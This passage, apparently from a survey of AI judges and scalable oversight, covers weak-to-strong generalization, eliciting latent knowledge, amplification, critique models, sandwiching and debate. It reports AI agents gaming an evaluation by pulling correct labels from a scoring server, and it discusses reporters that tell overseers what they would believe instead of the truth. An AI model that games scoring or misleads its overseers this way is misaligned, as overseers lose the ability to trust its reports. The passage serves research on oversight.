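- Training. The researchers rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the full set matched its earlier verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules.
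- Rewriting the rules. An automated process made ambiguous rules clearer and added explicit priorities and exemptions. The two best versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios consistent, while 4.0% went the other way.

The study compares each judge with itself, so it does not establish which verdict is right. A judge that sees only "Be concise and conversational" may wrongly flag a long report that the user asked for, and seeing the other rules could correct this. Liao and colleagues chose the single-rule verdicts as the training target but say that training in the other direction would be equally valid. They also cite a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026) on which checking criteria in separate calls gave better results. This is some evidence for the stricter verdicts. Consistency is weak evidence that a judge is right, because Lee (2026) found in *MCJudgeBench* that more accurate judges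 were not always more consistent.

The difference could also affect training. Developers who use written rules typically score a response against individual rules and combine the results. In a post about the study, Liao and colleagues say they believe this practice is part of what makes the inconsistency worse.

### Does the text or the judge decide?

One argument for written rules is that people can read and correct them. Anyone can read 16 principles, but, as Bai and colleagues note, nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of preference labels jointly require. When their trained model became too harsh and started adding stock phrases of reassurance, they rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and its behaviour seemed to improve. Judges' readings of a rubric can also shift with the prompt, so Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rulers*, propose locking the rubric's wording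 and tying each score to evidence, which can make scoring easier to check.

The opposing view is that when a judge interprets rules, its existing preferences decide the verdict. A case from the Princeton study supports this. A woman who has been drinking asks whether to take the wheel from her drunker husband, and the chatbot tells her to do so immediately. Given only the one-line rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, GPT-OSS-120B found a violation. Its reasoning appealed to what is typical in "policy" and cited a ban on advice to drive while impaired, which was not in its prompt. Given the full set of rules, it called the advice safe behaviour. A model's written reasoning may not accurately show how it reached a verdict, but the ban must have come from somewhere other than the prompt.

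When an OpenAI model fills a gap in OpenAI's rules this way, its guess may well be close to what OpenAI wanted. It has no comparable background for the shop, so its guess about what the shop wanted would reflect other people's policies.

Researchers could distinguish the two views using cases in which the rule and the majority preference disagree. They would collect conversations where most raters, without seeing any rule, prefer the answer that offers a refund. The judge would score the same answers with no rule, with a rule allowing only store credit, and with a rule allowing refunds. If its scores depend on the written rule alone, the judge should follow both rules about equally often. If it follows the refund rule 95% of the time and the store-credit rule 60% of the time, the 35-point gap measures how much its earlier preferences still affect its scores.

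The judge might pass with a clear rule but fail with a vague one, such as "opened goods may not qualify for a refund", or when the clear rule is one of 57, so researchers should test these versions too. For the vague rule, the shop's manager would have to record the right verdict for each conversation in advance. Without that record, researchers could measure whether judges agree with each other or with themselves, as He and Liao and their colleagues did, but not whether they understood what the manager meant.

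## Whether a judge can know more than its labels taught it

A judge trained on labels can draw on its pretraining, just as a judge given a rule does when it fills a gap in that rule. The pretraining text includes many complaints, reviews, apologies and arguments about what counts as good work, so the model may already have a concept close to what the raters wanted. In that case, the labels only need to indicate which concept to use.

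A judge model could need very few labels to learn what people want. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate concepts of a good answer, all equally likely. Choosing one takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so ten labels would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because most of the information comes from pretraining. But the concept people want has to be among the candidates, and the labels have to favour it over the others.

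### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this hope at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small pretrained model on correct labels and have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
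2. Train a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it has reached the ceiling. In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image model with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier built on a stronger image model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels (the ceiling) and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, for a PGR of 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. With a different strong model, the ceiling was 63.7% and the student reached 60.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The second student recovered a larger share of its gap but was less accurate because its ceiling was lower.

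The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size |
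| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, although training rewarded them only for matching the supervisors' labels. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

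Later work supports the idea that the improvement comes from pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of language-model checkpoints (copies saved during training). The ability to outperform a weak supervisor was absent at first and emerged in a distinct transition as pretraining progressed.

### Why reward modelling was the hard case

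The third task in the table is the one a judge performs, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues improved them by first training the student to continue the conversations in the preference data, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR. Combining this with stopping the training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a developer who needs this method would not have. Training a series of larger models, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

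Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language benchmarks and reward modelling as an open question. One possible explanation is that most of the benchmarks have definite right answers, whereas preference labels combine the standards of many raters. The student may therefore have no single concept that matches the preference labels.

PGR also means something different in reward modelling, because the "correct" labels are themselves people's preferences. A student with a PGR of 1 would predict the raters' preferences as well as a model trained directly on their labels, but it would also approve the headphones refund if the raters had. A high PGR therefore cannot show that a judge has recovered something the labels lack.

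### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, AI agents could search for better weak-to-strong methods themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The weak supervisor was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen 3-4B-Base, both small open-weight models. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

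Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which involved 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. Anthropic then applied the agents' best method to other tasks, where it recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

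*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical account of the experiment, describes several of the agents' methods. One, with a PGR of 0.78, first prompts the untrained student to pick the better response, using several prompt wordings and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on different kinds of example and combines the student's and supervisor's judgments by Bayes' rule. If the supervisor seems unreliable on an example, the new label depends mostly on the student's earlier judgment. The student trains on the new labels, and the process repeats.

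This method did not carry over to production. The researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and performance rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They found that the pretrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too simple. They tested only one idea at this scale, so the result does not rule out the approach.

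The agents also tried to game the task. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the supervisor. On coding problems, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

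Even without cheating, the agents had help that a real overseer would lack. They could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, and each score carried some information about the correct labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* acknowledges that this effectively made the test set a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 therefore shows what a search can find when every attempt can be scored against known answers, which isn't possible for intent that nobody has recorded.

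### Random mistakes and systematic omissions

A strong student can average out random mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 11 similar cases, with an independent 20% chance of getting each one wrong. The majority of the labels will be right about 99% of the time, so a student that treats the cases alike will learn the right verdict. Now suppose the supervisor is still wrong on 20% of all cases, but these are exactly the cases about opened goods. A student that learns this pattern will get every case about opened goods wrong too.

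Burns and colleagues compared two kinds of weak label with the same accuracy on a set of science questions, using simple classifiers that read a language model's internal features. When the errors came from a supervisor that used some of the same features as the student, the student could copy them and did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

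Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what a student inherits in a simplified setting, where the student is linear, has unlimited data and aims to minimise squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In the main case, the student filters out the second part completely:

student's error = its error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

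For example, a supervisor's squared error of 5 might consist of two parts, 4 and 1, and the student might have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part of the supervisor's error, its total error is 3, and it beats the supervisor. Its total error rises to 6 if it can represent only the larger part, even though the supervisor is equally accurate in both cases.

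This is a bad sign for the headphones labels, because any capable language model can represent the raters' preference for the friendly reply. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes the related point that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels produces an estimate that does not converge on the truth as the data grow.

Unlabelled examples alone cannot show whether a supervisor helps its student. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the supervisors give identical outputs, but a supervisor that helps the student in one world harms it in the other. Without correct labels, any procedure for deciding whether that supervisor helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A limited number of correct labels can settle the question, and how many are needed depends on the number of unresolved differences between the supervisors,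 not on the size of the student.

### Predicting the rater

A strong model could also learn the raters' mistakes by learning to predict the raters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this danger with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. In some of these futures, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond in place. To predict that picture, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

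The owners add a second component, the reporter, which uses that internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would fit these cases:

- A direct translator finds what the system knows about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

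The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout training, so the labels cannot separate them, as with "prefer accurate" and "prefer short". They differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, because the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people made mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

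A judge trained on preferences could similarly score replies by whether they keep to what the shop allows, or by whether a rater who had seen only the conversation would like them. In the headphones case, the label favours the second standard, and a model with more knowledge of people will apply that standard better.

Burns and colleagues simulated this danger by making the supervisor trivially easy to imitate. They added a remark to every question saying whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the extra confidence term it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. In their main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not continue with human supervisors. Pretraining text contains a lot of evidence about how people think,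 and probably much less about the mistakes of small language models.

Changing the training objective to favour the direct translator is difficult. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for more variable answers. A direct translator's answers vary more because they depend on what really happened, whereas a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a human simulator could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider, which would make its answers more variable but no more honest.

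These arguments are about the worst case. The Alignment Research Center rejects a training method if its researchers can describe a plausible situation, however unlikely, in which the method fails. The arguments show that correct answers in training do not guarantee an honest reporter, but they do not show how often training would produce a human simulator.

### Finding a concept without labels

If labels can lead a model to imitate its raters, a developer might try leaving them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label the data itself and then train on the result. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

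U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random. It then labels one example at a time, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

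The researchers illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Ruling out contradictions leaves four ways to label the claims as true or false. The model best predicts each label from the others when honesty and correct code are both labeled more harmless, because together those labels match an idea of harmlessness that it learned in pretraining.

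The table compares models trained on three kinds of label. The first column contains correct labels, except for Alpaca, a dataset of chatbot responses, where it contains crowdworkers' preferences.

| Task | Labels provided | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking grade-school maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
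| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the better Alpaca response | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

People were only about 60% accurate on the gender task, so the model had evidently picked up clues in pretraining that it could not have learned from human labels. The researchers chose the task to test for such knowledge, not because they wanted models to guess gender. For Alpaca, they measured accuracy against the majority vote of four people, so a higher score means closer agreement with the majority's preference.

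They also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labelled this way. The resulting assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, not from people, so they show only that the two assistants were about equally good by that model's standard.

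*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of methods like this one. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, or set of initial expectations, and coherence as a measure of how well a set of answers fits that prior. The search for coherent answers needs no labels, but the prior comes from a huge amount of human writing.

ICM can therefore find only what the model readily associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with an imaginary user who preferred whichever poem in a pair contained the word "sun". The model was told only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing. It would have the same trouble with the shop's refund policy. Even for familiar concepts, Wen and colleagues say that people still have to check whether the model interprets a written principle as its writers intended.

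### New questions and stronger answers

If training teaches a judge a general concept of correctness, the judge should apply it equally well to new questions and to answers from newer models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three judge models and three training methods. Each training example paired a right and a wrong answer to an Olympiad-style maths problem, both from the same model. The judges trained on answers from older models that solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and were then tested on answers from newer models that solved 42 to 50%.

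All nine judges, which were trained on older models' answers, did worse on newer models' answers than on older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. At least part of the drop came from their training data, because judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on older answers.

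The judges also lost some accuracy on questions they had not been trained on, even when the same models wrote the answers. They seem to have learned partly from features of particular questions and answers, which is a weakness when the policy they judge keeps changing.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained weak-to-strong reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The supervisors had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. One student, trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Another had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset and still did worse than its supervisor elsewhere. PGR divides the student's gain by the gap between the supervisor and the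 ceiling, and that gap was so small here that a modest gain produced a huge percentage.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels was damaging useful knowledge from pretraining, so they penalized the student when its internal representations moved too far from those of a frozen pretrained copy. This method was the best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new dataset. The datasets also come from different raters with different instructions, so a judge that follows one standard faithfully may be right to disagree with another.

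### Knowing what people want and scoring by it

A judge's internal state may contain the right verdict even if its score does not reflect it. Burns and colleagues looked for such unused knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. On a set of language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time when applied to the untrained student. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. When the researchers trained the student on the weak supervisor's labels and then trained a probe on correct labels, the probe was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the student itself.

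Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answer easier to read from the student's internal state, even though the student's outputs did not fully use it. But the researchers needed correct labels to fit the probe, so the information about which part of the internal state to trust came from outside the student.

The Alpaca results may be another example. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave about the same accuracy as training on crowdworkers' labels, and training on ICM's labels from a pretrained Llama model gave higher accuracy. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human labels used in GPT-4o's later training may limit its ability to judge helpfulness. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4o and Llama are different models.

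In the headphones case, a judge might detect that the friendly reply promises money the shop may not owe, yet score it highly because raters liked such replies. A few verdicts from the shop's manager on unauthorised promises might then be enough to make the judge use that information in its scores. The same verdicts could not teach the judge the shop's terms on, for instance, opened printer ink, unless one of them covered that topic.

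## Amplification: building a stronger judge from many small judgments

The shop's manager can check one reply about opened headphones, but nobody has time to check a 200-page report on a year of such replies. A judge model might also do badly if it scored the whole report at once. With amplification, it could instead check one claim at a time, and someone could combine the results into a verdict. If developers then train a model to reproduce the combined verdict, that model can help with harder questions.

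### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method for tasks too large for a person to do or evaluate, such as designing a transit system. Write H for the person and X for the model in training. One round runs as follows:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a smaller question that would help to answer it.
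2. A copy of X answers. H reads the answer and asks another small question, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer A to the original question.
4. Developers train X to give A when it receives Q directly, without any splitting.

The next round uses the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H has to work alone and X learns only the simple answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the same loop using Amp(M), which is a person answering a question with access to a model M. Developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

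A person cannot take part in millions of training examples, so developers train another model, H′, to predict which small questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ then produces the examples that X learns from.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, each of 64 items points to an item, and X must find where a chain of up to 63 steps ends. A 16-step question splits into two 8-step questions, so once X can answer 8-step questions, it can learn to answer 16-step questions directly. On all five tasks, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed about twice the computation per question, but only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program stood in for H, so the experiments do not show whether people can split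 real questions.

H's choices, rather than a reward function, define what a good answer is for X, and on real questions those choices include value judgments. To compare two transit designs, H might ask about cost, usefulness and risk, and then has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh one group's journeys against another's. The researchers hope X will learn these judgments along with the skills.

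### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, applied the same idea to judges. A reward model first learns from a person's unaided feedback, and developers use it to train an agent, A₁. At each later step k, the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the person evaluate the work of the new one, Aₖ. A reward model learns from this assisted feedback and supplies the rewards for Aₖ.

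One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and a person can judge the results well enough to train the assistants.

The list of aspects to check has to be complete, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for omissions. That agent might well point out that the list for the novel lacks pacing, which book reviews often discuss, but it would be less likely to point out that this publisher never accepts a cliffhanger ending. The proposal also assumes that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and it sets aside the question of whose preferences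 the agent should follow.

As k grows, the assistants do more of the evaluation and the person's feedback gets coarser. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described the aim as having machines do the cognitive labour of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences. He also said it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust an assistant, because its own work is too difficult for a person to check directly. A system might learn to recognise tasks that its overseers cannot evaluate, and disregard their preferences on those tasks.

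### A book summary, chapter by chapter

Suppose a reader wants to know how the marriage in a novel goes wrong. The author shows it through small details, such as an unanswered question in chapter 2 and a dinner left to go cold in chapter 5. There are two candidate summaries of the book. One lists the main events, and the other adds that the couple come to resent each other. A judge has to choose between them without reading the novel:

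1. Someone decides what to ask about each chapter.
2. A model answers that question for every chapter.
3. The judge compares the two candidates with the chapter answers and picks one.
4. Developers train a new model to imitate the judge's verdicts.

If the question in step 1 is "What are the main events?", step 2 leaves out the cold dinner because it is trivial within its own chapter. In step 3 the judge finds no support for the resentment and may reject the better summary as inaccurate. The new model then learns this verdict in step 4.

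The reader's preference could enter in step 1, if someone also asked how the couple treat each other in each chapter. It could also enter in step 3, through an instruction that relationships matter more than events, but by then the judge would have to go back to the novel for the details. The data-processing inequality rules out recovering them from the chapter answers alone. Even if someone asks the extra question in step 1, step 4 can still lose the preference if too few training examples reflect it.

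In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI ran a process of this kind on whole books. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, about 200 in an average book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Labelers compared summaries at each level, but judged each one only against the text that the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries, so labelers could rate a higher summary as perfect even if it missed something that a lower one had dropped. The researchers would have preferred to let labelers consult the book, but the models of the time could not take in enough text. Each label would also have cost over 50 times as much if the labeler had to read the whole book first.

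For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than human summaries. Scores for whole books were lower than scores for any single step because mistakes from each level carried over to the next.

Wu and colleagues say that splitting may not handle small signs of love or resentment. They also found mistakes caused by missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and mistakenly described the request as a marriage proposal.

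### Three assumptions

Amplification assumes that the task can be split, that the base judge is reliable on the small questions, and that imitation does not add errors faster than splitting removes them.

The first assumption allows an inefficient split, as long as a person with several copies of X does somewhat better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues suggest that even a 10% improvement would give X something to learn from. As evidence that this is realistic, they point to organisations that outperform any of their members.

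A numerical example shows how the other two assumptions work. Suppose X gets a hard question wrong 15% of the time. H splits it into four parts, all of which X must get right, and X errs on each part 2% of the time, independently. The combined answer is then wrong about 7.8% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). Training X to imitate the combined answers is worthwhile if it adds less than 7.2 percentage points of error. If X errs on each part 5% of the time instead, the combined answer is wrong 18.5% of the time, and H would do better not to split the question.

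The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If every copy of X judges that a warm apology excuses a false promise, the four answers H receives will all have the same bias.

### What splitting can reveal about a standard

Suppose the manager gives the judge the shop's terms and one rule, never to promise a customer money the shop does not owe. A judge might approve a long, polite reply when it reads the reply as a whole, but reject it after answering three small questions: does the reply promise money, on what condition, and do the terms allow it? Splitting the judgment this way reveals a consequence of the rule that the judge had missed. The prompt already contained everything necessary, and splitting increases the usable information in it.

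The third question can't be answered reliably without the terms, and neither further splitting nor more rounds of training will change that. Someone who works at the shop could answer it, but the information would then come from that person. Splitting is still useful because it helps find out what to ask.

The same applies to a preference. Each copy of X answers its small question by X's standard, and H combines the answers by H's standard. If neither standard gives any weight to whether the shop will honour a promise, the final verdict won't either, however many parts the question is split into.

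One reply to this argument is that people's standards change when they see consequences. A rater who preferred the friendly refund might reject it on learning that staff will turn the customer away at the counter. The amplified verdict would then be closer to what the rater wants than any of the rater's earlier labels. Christiano and colleagues do not make this reply directly, but they contrast amplification with methods that try to infer what people would prefer if they could think without their usual limits. They think behaviour alone cannot identify such preferences. Amplification avoids the inference by helping people think the question through.

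The reply is right that reflection can produce a judgment that no label contained, but that judgment still has to come from someone. While the rater takes part, a change of mind is new human input. Once H′ has taken over, the system can only predict how the rater would react, based on recorded reactions and pretraining. Reflection can also lead people to different conclusions. Another rater might see the same consequence and decide that the shop's policy is mean and that staff should honour the refund anyway.

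It is also hard to check whether the amplified verdict is the one people would reach. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists choosing a suitable target and verifying that a method comes close to it as two basic problems for scalable oversight. If the target is what the rater would endorse after full reflection, nobody has a record of it to compare the verdict with.

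### Critiques that help raters

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler kind of assistance, in which a model points out flaws and a person decides whether they are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. Raters who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. On the model's own summaries, assistance also lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, so a judge trained on the assisted ratings would have learned a stricter standard.

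To check whether raters were accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to spot. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters. The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters', so most of the extra criticisms were sound.

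The critic had learned from people in the same pool as the raters it was helping. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their raters more careful, which doesn't give them a new standard. They also found that models could recognise flawed answers better than they could explain the flaws, which means some relevant knowledge never reached the raters. They saw no clear sign that this gap shrank as models got larger.

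McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the method to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and rated several critiques of the program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train a critic called CriticGPT. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The critic's skill thus depended partly on information that people had put into the data and that an ordinary reviewer would not have had.

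On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". People reviewed answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers for the first group, but they suggest that many answers labelled "flawless" had serious faults.

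CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did, and teams of a person and the critic fell in between. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic may remove some human biases from the labels and add consistent new ones. They did not train a policy on the assisted labels, so the effect on a finished model remained unknown.

### Sandwiching

Testing whether assistance works is hard when nobody can answer the questions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a way around this called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts judge those results at the end.

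In a first, simplified experiment, participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words under a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the whole story. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each result comes from four people and 100 questions. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group whose unaided score was higher than the model's, which broke the conditions of the design.

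The design assumes that the participants want the right outcome and lack only skill or knowledge. Success therefore shows that people can get expertise from an unreliable model, but not that they can get a preference that neither they nor the model has. Leike adds that sandwiching works only for tasks where there are experts to trust, so it cannot directly test oversight of tasks beyond the experts' ability.

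### Critiques of critiques

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, checking a critique may be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tests whether this pattern continues at higher levels of critique. A first-level critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, explains which reasoning is sound and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the question, both answers and two first-level critiques, then answers the question too. A third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques.

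The researchers recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees. In the first experiment, people wrote all the answers and critiques. In the second, a smaller or a larger Qwen2.5 model wrote the answers and all the lower critiques, and a person wrote only the last critique. The second experiment used harder questions, on which the models did better than the people. The table shows how often people were right.

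| Whose work people judged | Own answer | First-level critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's, maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Other people's, English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B's, maths | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B's, maths | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B's, English | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
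| Qwen2.5 72B's, English | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

When people judged people, accuracy rose at every level. Part of the gain comes from having more people work on each question, since a third-level critique builds on six earlier pieces of work. But the critiques also did better than a simple majority vote with about the same total effort, which reached 85.9% in maths and 57.0% in English, so the number of people doesn't explain the whole gain. The last level alone added little in maths, where a vote among second-level critiques already reached 91.2%.

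When people judged AI, the first critique helped in all four settings, and people were more accurate than the answers they were reading. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four. The percentages correspond to 64 questions per setting, so the drops are only one, three and two questions and could be due to chance. Even so, the results give no good evidence that a third level helps. When judging the smaller model's work in English, people at the third level were slightly less accurate than the model's own second-level critiques.

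In most tests, models that judged their own work struggled to beat their first answers, at any level of critique. To find out why, Wen and colleagues sorted cases by whether the two inputs to a critic were right. At the first level, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both inputs were right, 55.5% when only one was, and 1.1% when both were wrong. Given two wrong inputs, Gemma 2 9B still reached the right answer 13.6% of the time at the first level but only 2.7% at the third. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be better critics.

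The experiment in which people judged AI largely avoided this problem because the researchers had removed every question that the model always got wrong. On those questions, there is no correct answer for a critique to start by picking. The headphones case could easily be one of them. A model without the shop's terms may write two replies that both promise a refund, and the critics would then debate which promise is better worded.

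## Debate: letting models argue before a weaker judge

A critic that has nothing to gain from finding a fault may miss it. Debate gives a second model a reason to look, because it wins if it convinces the judge that the first model is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly:

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
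2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent told the most useful truth.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

Once training is over, developers can use an agent's answer without running the debate.

If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. They follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle. They don't discuss the beaches or the weather, on the assumption that each agent has picked its strongest point. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

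### How a weak judge can decide a hard question

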